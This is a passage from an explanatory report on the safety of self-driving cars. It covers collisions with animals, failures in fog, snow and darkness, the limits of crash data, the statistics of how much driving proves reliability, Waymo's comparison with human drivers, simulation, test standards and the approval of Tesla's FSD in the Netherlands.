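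Version 15 also monitors the driver less strictly in the driving profiles for higher speeds, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, while the camera that watches the driver should work more often for people wearing hats or sunglasses. The sunglasses improvement matters in low sun, when drivers wear them and the outside cameras are most exposed to glare. Relaxing the monitoring at higher speeds is harder to justify on safety grounds, because the car travels farther before a late driver responds.

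### A cat, a dog, a duck and a deer

Collisions with animals have led to fewer official inquiries than fog has, but to more public anger. In San Francisco in October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a neighbourhood shop. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping for passengers.

If that account is right, better long-range detection would not have helped, because sensors on the roof and sides of a car leave a blind area beneath it. To protect a cat there, the software would have to detect it before it went under the car, keep it in memory until it came out, and hold the car still in the meantime. Software that deletes an object soon after the sensors lose it would treat the space as empty. A human driver might also have missed the cat, but might have heard a bystander shout.

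A few weeks later another Waymo car in the city, carrying children, hit a dog. Waymo said the dog was small, unleashed and in the roadway. Only the car's recordings could show whether the car detected the dog too late, detected it but couldn't stop, or misjudged where it would run.

In Austin, Texas, in spring 2026, a test car from the self-driving company Avride ran over a duck that had left her nest by a park lake. A witness said the car did not slow down, according to *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026). He also said it had driven through a stop sign moments earlier, while the person in the driver's seat had their hands off the wheel. Avride denied the claim about the stop sign, citing the car's data, and said it was investigating. It temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake.

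That response protected the remaining ducks but did not fix the detection problem. Avoiding known animal spots can work for a test fleet in one neighbourhood, but a car on a country road cannot avoid every place where a deer might cross. The software may have failed to detect the duck, or it may have detected an object and classified it as too small to brake for. The person at the wheel also did not intervene, which complicates the case.

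Braking hard for a small animal may not always be right, because an emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision if another vehicle is close behind. Many human drivers would slow down for a duck on an empty park road but drive on if a truck was following them on a highway. To make the same distinction, a self-driving car has to detect the duck early enough to brake gently.

Cases with large animals are harder to document. In October 2024 a Tesla owner posted a dashcam video of his car hitting a deer on a dark road without slowing down, and said that FSD was driving. Such a video can show that the car did not brake, but not whether the software detected the deer, and viewers have to trust the owner about whether FSD was on. The same limits apply to videos of successful swerves, which owners may post to show that the system works.

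In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA counts an impact with another road user or with property as a crash if it causes damage, injury or death. A pet may count as property, but it is unclear whether a wild duck counts as property or a road user. A collision with a deer would usually qualify because it dents the car, but one with a hedgehog would not. NHTSA's reporting rules apply only to crashes in the United States, so its data would not include a collision with a kangaroo in Australia.

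### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

On 3 October 2026 Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He wrote that the main remaining problem at night was pets that are hard to see: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." The service had started in June 2025 with invited riders between 6 a.m. and midnight, and Tesla later cut the hours, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

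A calculation supports Musk's emphasis on contrast. From 50 km/h a car stops in about 19 metres, including half a second for the system to react. At that distance a kitten 15 centimetres tall spans about 0.45 degrees of the view. If each camera pixel covers 0.04 degrees, the kitten is about 11 pixels high, which is enough for a detector to detect it in good light. At city speeds the kitten is therefore large enough in the image, but it is hard to detect because its pixels are nearly as dark as those around them.

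Lidar would make the kitten's brightness less important and its size more important. With beams 0.4 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, a lidar would get only one or two rows of points from the kitten at 19 metres. Finer spacing would give more rows. Waymo's cars carry lidar and still hit a cat and a dog, although most sensors would have missed the cat because it was under the car.

Musk also wrote that cameras "can see very well in the dark" when the software counts photons. That is hard to reconcile with closing the service at 11 p.m. because of dark animals, unless he meant what the cameras should eventually achieve. His admission about the animals is more credible because it explains a limit on his own company's business. Other factors, such as demand or staffing, may also have influenced the hours.

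Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has argued that the safety of camera-only systems stops improving too early, even with more data and training. He has a competing product to sell, and Potter reports no figures for when the improvement supposedly stops. However, cost has become a weaker argument against lidar, which the carmaker Rivian prices at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

The later closing time would let Tesla test whether its cameras are ready for the rest of the night, if it published how many animals its cars detected, avoided and hit in the added hour and how far they drove. A statement that the extra hour had gone well would not be enough, because the cars may encounter very few grey kittens in a month of such hours.

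### Snow and flooded roads

A robotaxi company can call its whole fleet off the road in bad weather, which the maker of privately owned cars cannot do. Waymo did this in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025, during a flash flood warning. In private Teslas, each owner decides whether to use FSD in a storm.

Floodwater is hard for obstacle detection systems to identify because it lies flat, and they mostly detect things that stick up from the road. In a camera image, a flooded dip may resemble a wet road. Still water also returns few lidar points, so the road can appear clear of obstacles.

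The car also has to estimate the water's depth. Suppose a road slopes down by 3% towards an underpass and the water begins ten metres before the lowest point. The water at the lowest point is then 30 centimetres deep, which can be enough to carry a small car away if it flows fast. A car with a detailed stored map could work out the depth by comparing the height of the water's edge with the mapped height of the road beneath the water. Without such a map, the car can detect only the water's surface, which looks the same whether the water is 3 centimetres deep or 30. Better detection of deep puddles, one of Tesla's claims for version 15, would therefore require judging depth from the surroundings, such as a partly submerged kerb or the behaviour of other cars.

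The South Korean recordings showed that in snow, a clear sensor cover matters as much as the detector. A taxi that works for many hours needs heaters, wipers or regular cleaning, and a way to stop safely if they fail. In 2025 Waymo named Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis, which all have snowy winters, as future locations. This suggests the company is confident about driving in snow, but it could still suspend service on the worst days.

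Tesla's weather limits for the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, are vague. A guide for emergency services says it operates day and night in moderate rain, fog or snow, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. "Moderate" fog could mean anything from light mist to fog that removes most of an object's contrast at 40 metres. Because passengers can't take over, the car or its operator has to recognise when conditions are worse than moderate. InsideEVs reports that NHTSA asked Tesla how its robotaxis cope with poor weather, and that Tesla claimed confidentiality for all its answers.

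Service pauses make sense for safety, but they mean that a company's crash rate covers only the conditions in which its cars drove. If a fleet in Minneapolis stayed parked during blizzards and floods, a low crash rate would be good evidence about its safety on ordinary winter days and almost none about its safety in those conditions. Similarly, the crash rate of a taxi service that stops at 11 p.m. is almost no evidence about its safety later at night. To interpret these rates, outsiders need to know the hours and conditions in which the cars were available.

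### Why crash reports do not give a failure rate

The nine Tesla crashes show that cars have failed in this way more than once on public roads. They also refute the claim that FSD can operate in all conditions, if "operate" means operate safely. Fog chamber tests cannot provide this evidence because they do not include the driver, the traffic or the software version that customers use.

Estimating how often the failure occurs requires knowing the distance driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust. Nine cases among 3.2 million cars works out to one car in 356,000, but that rate is meaningless because some owners never use FSD and others use it every day. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven in each mode, including manual driving. Those figures would allow a much better estimate, but they would not separate driving in fog from driving in clear weather.

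Drivers also choose when to use the system. If many owners switch FSD off in fog, the cars drive most of their FSD distance in good conditions, and the average crash rate is lower than the rate in fog would be. Owners who believe the claims about whiteout conditions may leave it on. Comparing FSD's average with the average for human drivers hides these differences. In a June 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, US senator Edward Markey criticises Tesla's comparisons with human drivers as weak and misleading (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

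Crash counts also leave out failures that the human driver corrects. If FSD failed to detect vehicles in fog and attentive drivers prevented 95% of the resulting collisions, nine crashes would correspond to 180 failures. If drivers prevented 99%, nine crashes would correspond to 900. The same number of crashes can therefore come from much worse software with better drivers. Without a driver, the collisions that drivers had prevented would happen too, unless the software was designed to slow down or stop on its own.

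The true number may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A robotaxi company records every trip and can search its data after a collision, while a carmaker may have only what a damaged private car transmitted. As a result, a company that finds and reports more of its crashes can look less safe than one that misses them.

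Owner complaints are no substitute for company reports. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) listed none when the agency opened its engineering analysis. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla. Some drivers may not have complained because they didn't realise that the cameras were impaired, and others may have blamed themselves because the manual makes them responsible for watching the road.

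Outsiders may be unable to interpret even a reported crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe how little information the redacted federal records contain about three further deaths. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. Autopilot and FSD are also different systems, so a combined count is of little use for judging either. In NHTSA's visibility investigation, a crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This rule sensibly includes crashes in which the driver took over too late, but it can also include crashes that FSD did nothing to cause.

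The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla's safety records. In 2026, a federal judge ruled that the company's crash narratives and software versions may stay confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not convinced that the same applied to data on operational design domains. The narratives are the records most likely to include details such as low sun, dust or a deer, and the software version is needed to tell whether an update helped. Without this information, outsiders may be able to count crashes but not determine what caused them.

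## How much driving would show reliability in a new environment

If a company's cars have driven only a short distance in fog without crashing, that may just be luck. Statisticians can calculate how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable, and for rare conditions that distance is usually longer than any company's cars have driven.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a probability r of crashing in each kilometre, independently of what happens in the others. The probability of driving one kilometre without a crash is 1 − r, so the probability of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is almost exactly exp(−rn).

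After n kilometres without a crash, the usual convention is to reject any value of r that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, and r is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, a car that has driven a million kilometres without a crash has, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most three crashes per million kilometres. Its true rate may be far lower, but that distance is too short to show it.

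*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles (442 million kilometres), without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance would fall to 64 million miles.

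These distances assume no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that they are no worse. If their true death rate were 20% lower, the company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair in general, but the 11 billion miles would include about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well, and the rule of three does not use the normal distribution.

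Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to test a car's injury rate. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a self-driving car's rate is no higher.

### Why total distance says little about fog or kangaroos

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million kilometres without a crash, one million of them in fog. The 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 0.03 per million kilometres overall, but 3 per million kilometres in fog. The other 99 million kilometres don't lower the fog bound, because a fleet that never crashes in clear air but averages three crashes per million kilometres in fog would still have a 5% chance of driving the full distance without a crash.

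If fog makes up 1% of driving, a fleet has to cover 27.5 billion miles to drive the 275 million miles in RAND's estimate in fog. If thick fog makes up 0.01%, as estimated for North America, the fleet would have to cover 2.75 trillion miles, nearly as far as all Americans drive in a year.

Human drivers probably also have more fatal crashes per mile in fog, which would shorten the required distance. If their rate in fog were ten times the average, a tenth of the distance would be enough. But few records show how far people drive in fog, so this comparison lacks a reliable human figure too.

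An animal that lives in only one region creates a similar problem. Suppose the same fleet has never hit a large animal, and drove two million of its 100 million kilometres in kangaroo country. If a kangaroo enters a car's path once every 50,000 kilometres there, the fleet has had 40 such encounters. Its record would still be consistent with hitting a kangaroo in about 7% of encounters. At that rate, a thousand cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year in the region would have 1,000 encounters and hit about 70 kangaroos a year. If the fleet has never driven there, n is zero and the rule gives no bound.

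### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
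|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For both, Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

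Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward, which favours its own cars, by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the rate for serious injuries, and there the figures work out to three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Even the upper bound for three events, 7.8 crashes in 271.3 million miles, is about a seventh of the human rate.

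Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used peer-reviewed methods and published the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in four of the cities from 2021 to 2024, according to CBS Colorado's *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. The institute also relied on Waymo's data, so its study checks the method more than the accuracy of the records.

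Dividing the data by city leaves less evidence for each city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of the five areas, so the rule of three applies directly to them. The rates are again per million miles.

| Area | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Human rate | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
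| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles the upper bound is far below the human rate. In Austin it is only just below, and it would be slightly above with the two-sided interval that Waymo prefers, which uses 3.7 instead of 3. In Atlanta, Waymo's listed reduction of 100% is compatible with a rate higher than that of human drivers, because drivers with the human rate would have had no serious injuries over the same distance about 15% of the time. Atlanta is new to the company but not an unusual place to drive, and even there 8.6 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's serious-injury rate is lower than the human rate. They are enough to show this for injuries of any kind, which are more common.

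The data also do not cover deaths separately. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the company considers this too few for a significant result on deaths.

### Which roads and climates the comparison covers

Waymo notes that none of the five areas has appreciable snowfall. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company will not collect passenger miles for now. It suspended freeway rides in all its markets in November 2026 after a ban in California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, while the human figures include people who drove through them.

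The data therefore strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on city streets in warm or mild parts of the United States. They don't show how the cars would handle snow, country roads or moose. They show little even about how the cars handle animals in these cities, because hitting a cat doesn't injure a person or set off an airbag.

The size of the reduction may also depend on which types of crash are common in a place. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In a place where each type made up half of human drivers' injury crashes, the overall reduction would be 72%, even if the cars drove exactly as well as before. Slippery roads could plausibly increase the share of rear-end crashes.

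Waymo's hardware is also changing. The company had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, when it was just beginning driverless operation with its sixth-generation system. The cars in Denver use that system, so most of Waymo's record comes from cars with different sensors, driven in a different climate.

### Counting encounters instead of crashes

A company can learn faster from events that are more common than crashes. In the kangaroo example, showing that the car fails in at most 1% of encounters takes 300 encounters without a failure, or 15 million kilometres. But a car may pass 20 kangaroos by the roadside for each one that enters its path. If the company counts all of them and checks whether the car detected each one early enough to brake, it reaches 300 encounters after about 700,000 kilometres. If the car misses six of the 300, the company can still estimate a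 miss rate of about 2%, with an upper bound of about 4%.

This saving is possible only if a car's ability to detect animals beside the road predicts its ability to detect them in the road. Volvo's trouble with kangaroos is a reason to doubt this, because the reported distance error appeared when the animals hopped. A car with this fault could still score very well in a test with 300 kangaroos grazing by the roadside.

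The company must also know about the animals its car missed, which the car's own detector doesn't record. A separate thermal camera could find some of them. Reviewers can also search earlier images for every animal the car detected late, though this doesn't recover animals the car never detected. The encounters also have to be reasonably independent, because thirty kangaroos in one paddock in the same evening light are closer to one test than to thirty.

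### Driving where the hazard is common

A test team can also drive where fog or animals are common. If fog makes up 20% of driving in a valley at dawn, the team needs five million kilometres there to collect one million in fog, compared with 100 million in ordinary driving. This assumes that fog in the valley resembles fog elsewhere, which needs checking because droplet size alone can change a lidar's range. The crash rate from such a route must also be weighted by how common fog is in normal service, or it will make the car look worse than it is.

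Waymo has prepared for winter by driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada, and had covered "tens of thousands of miles" in snow by October 2025, according to its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). If that meant 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the five warmer areas. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash. The company has since tested through another winter, so its total is higher. Driving with a trained specialist at the wheel is also weaker evidence about crashes, because the specialist may prevent them. Distances of this size are enough to train the software and find frequent faults, but not to establish a low crash rate.

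### Replaying recorded encounters

Once a fleet has recorded 500 encounters with deer, engineers can run every new version of the software on the recordings. These contain real light, fur and image noise, which no simulation is certain to reproduce exactly. Replaying them is particularly good for showing when an update has made detection worse.

Testing new software on recorded drives assumes that the recordings still match what the car would experience. If the new software brakes at 8 metres per second squared, half a second earlier than the old software did, the car is one metre behind its recorded position after that half second and three metres behind after a full second. Once the positions differ, the recorded images show the deer from the wrong place. The recordings are therefore a fair test of detection up to the first braking, but whether the car would have avoided the deer has to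 be partly simulated.

Recordings from an old camera don't test a new one, and the engineers have to keep the test recordings out of the training data. Running the software a hundred times on the same 500 deer encounters still tests only 500 encounters. If it has no failures, the rule of three (3/n) gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate, and only for the kinds of deer, road and weather in the recordings.

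### Simulated crashes and generated elephants

Simulation lets engineers continue a scene after the car has changed its behaviour. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fleet would have needed to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter such crashes. However, they happened in a desert suburb, and a simulation that gives the planning software a ready-made list of objects does not test detection.

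Newer simulators produce the sensor data as well. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar points from engineers' plain-language descriptions of a scene. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, which Waymo trained further to produce lidar data. The examples include an elephant, a lion and a Texas longhorn on the road, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a flooded street with floating furniture. Engineers can also change the weather in a recorded drive, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would supposedly have recorded.

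Simulation is useful for testing planning almost regardless of how realistic the images are. For example, an engineer can check whether the car stops for an elephant once the software has detected it. The simulation's usefulness for detection depends on how closely its data match real sensor data, and the announcement gives no measurements of this.

Simulated sensor data may differ from what a car would record on the road. A video shows an elephant's colour and shape but not how much of a laser pulse its skin reflects in the infrared, so the model has to estimate that from other objects. The generated snow may look right on the bridge without reproducing the ice on a lidar cover that caused much of the loss in South Korea. Waymo's announcement also does not mention radar data, although its cars carry six radars. In other research, simulated results have differed widely from real ones. The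 two kangaroo networks of Saleh and colleagues were three points apart on simulated images and 31 points apart on real ones.

To test the generator, a company could use it to recreate real encounters that were not in its training data, then compare whether and at what distance the detector found the animal in each version. The real encounters don't have to happen on a highway. Volvo filmed moose in a safari park, and a car with Waymo's sensors could record elephants and lions in one.

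The number of pairs would limit what the simulation could prove. Suppose the detector gives the same result on the real and generated versions in all 100 pairs. By the rule of three, the results could still differ in up to 3% of encounters. Even if the car then detected the animal in every one of ten million generated scenes, its real miss rate could be about 3%. More real pairs would reduce that figure, but more generated scenes would not.

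### Whether evidence from one place counts in another

Waymo argues that evidence of reliability in one city can apply to another. It describes its software as a single system that can handle both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. Denver had a warm, dry winter while Waymo was testing there. Fish reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that the company said snow in other cities had prepared the whole fleet, because "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". Waymo also argues that good results in existing cities build confidence in its approval process, and therefore in the results that process will produce in new cities.

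Miles driven in other cities are some evidence of reliability in a new one. Brakes work the same way in Denver as in Phoenix, and pedestrians look much the same. Ignoring 271 million miles because the city has changed would waste good evidence and could delay a service that prevents injuries.

But despite its good general record, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company is also more cautious in practice than in its argument. It opened its Denver service in September but was still testing its cars in snow there in late November. Scott Moura, a Berkeley professor who considers Waymo's lower crash rate for pedestrians and cyclists important, told KUNC in *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) that it remains to be seen whether the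 cars are safer in Denver's bad weather.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), from the University of Warwick, proposes giving the old driving less weight, and criticises the habit of either reusing all of it or discarding it. The developer would also state openly how confident they are that the new environment is no worse. The method then calculates a cautious bound from all the prior assumptions that fit this partial knowledge, instead of choosing one.

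A simplified example shows what such a calculation can achieve. Suppose a car's record elsewhere suggests 0.01 serious crashes per million kilometres. Its developer is 90% sure that the rate in snow is the same, and otherwise expects 1 per million. Before any driving in snow, the expected rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

about eleven times the old one, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt. If the car then drives three million kilometres in snow without a serious crash, Bayes' rule reduces the doubt to 0.6% and the expected rate to 0.016. Someone who ignored the earlier record could, after the same distance, only rule out rates above 1 per million.

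The result depends heavily on the 90% confidence. With 50%, the expected rate after the same driving would be 0.06, almost four times as high. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. A developer therefore needs evidence for that confidence, and a long record in sunshine provides little evidence of safety in snow. Detection distances measured in snow would be much better evidence.

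The most defensible approach is probably to split the reliability claim into parts that existing evidence still supports and parts that need new tests. A developer moving from Phoenix to Denver can reuse its evidence on traffic lights and on braking on dry roads, but should test detection and braking in snow afresh. One moving to rural Australia would have to do the same for kangaroos. Some general driving in the new place is still necessary, because a new landscape can also disturb the detection of familiar objects. But the tests for a new hazard can concentrate on a few hundred encounters with it, while retesting the whole system would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

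## Test tracks, standards and official approval

On a test track, engineers can stage hundreds of encounters with one hazard in a few weeks. They can send the same dummy across the road at the same speed until they know how often a car stops for it. Official approval tests and published track tests of production cars rarely include such repeated trials for animals or bad weather.

### Braking tests in rain and in the dark

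In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested automatic emergency braking and lane keeping in simulated rain on a closed course. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021). At 35 mph (56 km/h) they hit it in 33%, and lane-keeping systems let the cars leave their lane 69% of the time, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*.

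Speed alone could explain much of the difference between the two braking results. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 15 metres from 35 mph. A system that detects the vehicle from 12 metres away would therefore avoid it only at the lower speed.

AAA simulated rain by spraying water over the windscreen from a nozzle. This fairly tests a camera behind the glass but hardly tests radar, because the air ahead and the radar's cover stay dry. The cars were 2020 models, so the failure rates do not describe cars on sale in 2026. AAA's complaint that testers often work in near-perfect conditions, reported in *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather* (Maile and Simmons, 2021), still applies.

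In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a test in which it drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black, white or reflective clothing. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective strips, which help human drivers see people at night, seemed to make detection harder for the Honda and the Mazda.

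Pedestrians are on every detector's class list, so the domain shift was only in their appearance. One plausible cause is that headlights turn the strips into a few bright bars that look little like the people in the training images. The Subaru used two forward cameras, while the other two cars combined a camera with radar. Three cars are too few to tell whether the sensors or the training caused the difference in results.

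Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars in Europe, changed its protocols in 2026. Its crash avoidance tests use dummies of cars, motorcyclists, cyclists, adults and children, at roughly 10 to 80 km/h depending on the scenario. The new protocols vary the scenarios more, so a carmaker gains less by tuning its system to a few fixed scenarios. Euro NCAP scores each model separately, so it has no overall failure rate to compare with AAA's.

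### Why ratings leave out moose and fog

None of these three programmes uses an animal as a target, and no official test appears to use one either. In the Swedish "moose test", drivers swerve around traffic cones to check that the car stays stable. Swedish researchers have built a moose dummy, but for crash tests, which measure damage to the car and not whether its sensors detect the animal. The nearest exception is a 2025 highway test by the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, which reportedly included a dummy wild boar, but this was a media test, not an official one.

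Euro NCAP's standard braking tests have long required dry weather and visibility of more than one kilometre, which excludes fog by definition. The 2024 US braking rule includes tests with pedestrians in the dark, but it also excludes rain, snow and fog from its test conditions.

One practical reason for this is that two identical cars must get the same score, and natural fog can change between runs. A realistic kangaroo dummy would also be difficult to build because it would have to hop. But a moose-shaped target could probably ride on the moving platforms that already carry dummy pedestrians, and testers can wet a camera's view in a repeatable way, as AAA did with a nozzle.

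### From a kangaroo at dusk to a list of tests

Suppose a company wants to operate a self-driving car on unsealed roads in inland Australia, including at dusk. Two international standards can help it turn this plan into tests. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain. It sorts the conditions under three headings, which the company might fill in like this:

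| Heading | Entry for this road | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Rural, unsealed, two-way, no lane markings | Stored map, cameras |
| Environmental conditions | Dry, dusk, low sun ahead, dust behind other vehicles | Clock, light level, lidar backscatter |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 80 km/h, little traffic, kangaroos | Speed sensor, map of kangaroo areas |

The company cannot usefully write "no kangaroos" in the last row, because a car that failed to detect a kangaroo would also fail to detect that it had left its domain. The company can exclude places or hours in which kangaroos are common. Otherwise, it has to include kangaroos in the domain and test for them.

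ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when no part of the car is broken. The developer looks for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them. In this example, one weakness could be the assumption that an animal's lowest visible point touches the road, and the hop would trigger it. Low sun and dust could trigger other weaknesses.

The developer then has to work out how much each weakness matters. Suppose that a kangaroo leaves a bush 12 metres to the side of the car's path and hops towards it at 6 metres a second, so it arrives after two seconds. The car detects it at once, takes half a second to start braking and slows by 5 metres per second squared on gravel. At a speed of v metres a second, it is 2v metres away and needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop. It stops in time if

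0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 2v, so v ≤ 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h.

If the kangaroo's hop distorts the distance reading and delays braking by another half second, the highest safe speed falls to 36 km/h. At the planned 80 km/h, the car cannot stop in time in either case. Besides fixing the distance error, the company would have to lower the speed at dusk or make the car slow down whenever it detects a kangaroo near the road.

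Combining three speeds, three hop heights, three light levels, and air with or without dust gives 54 test cases, or 540 runs if each case is run ten times. If the car passes every run, its failure rate over this mix of cases is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. For any single case, ten passes only rule out failure rates above about 26%, so a fault that appears only in high hops through dust could still be common.

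ISO 21448 also requires developers to search for hazards they don't yet know about. The effect of a kangaroo's hop was presumably one of these for Volvo before its engineers filmed at Tidbinbilla. But the standard doesn't list Australian animals or set a pass mark. Developers choose their own criteria and have to justify them, so two companies can follow the standard and test very different things.

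### Rules on weather, animals and leaving the domain

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways until they ask the driver to take over. Its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The system must also recognise conditions that shorten its range and respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. NHTSA is examining a similar capability in Tesla's cars, but the regulation doesn't apply to Tesla's system because it is driver assistance.

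A UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, and the UN's vehicle regulation forum is due to vote on it in June. Such regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so this one is unlikely to apply before the end of 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer defines the system's operational design domain, documents the case that the system is safe within that domain, and reports incidents once the cars are in use. The system must recognise when it is leaving its domain and bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.

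Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer similarly declares the conditions in which the vehicle can drive, including weather. The vehicle must make a controlled stop or a comparable manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of those conditions. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects that self-driving vehicles could appear on Finnish roads as early as 2028.

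In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in a comparison with Europe. No federal rule requires a self-driving car to pass a test in fog or with an animal before it goes on the road. To get a permit in California, a company must also describe the car's operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it.

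These rules mostly cover weather by relying on the manufacturer's own description of the conditions the system is designed for. None appears to set a detection distance for animals, so a regulator who wants evidence on moose detection has to ask for it.

### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. The system conflicted with UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance, so the approval relies on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. That article allows new technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe.

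Tesla's published evidence, *Article 39*, lists five exemption requests. Two would let the system start manoeuvres without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, one for highways and one for other roads. The other three concern manoeuvres while the driver is distracted, sharper cornering, and driving above the detected speed limit. None concerns how well the cameras must detect objects, which may help explain why the public debate has been mostly about drivers and speed.

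According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority made more than 1,000 test runs of its own and tested for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in "extreme" weather. It also checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. RDW does not define "extreme" or give results by type of weather, and it notes that it cannot always disclose commercially sensitive information.

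RDW has since required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June it said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That averages about 600 kilometres per car, all driven in spring and early summer. The figures are useful evidence about how the system handles ordinary Dutch driving, but they provide almost no evidence about how it handles snow.

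Tesla also compares crash rates, shown in the table as major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. The human drivers were driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking.

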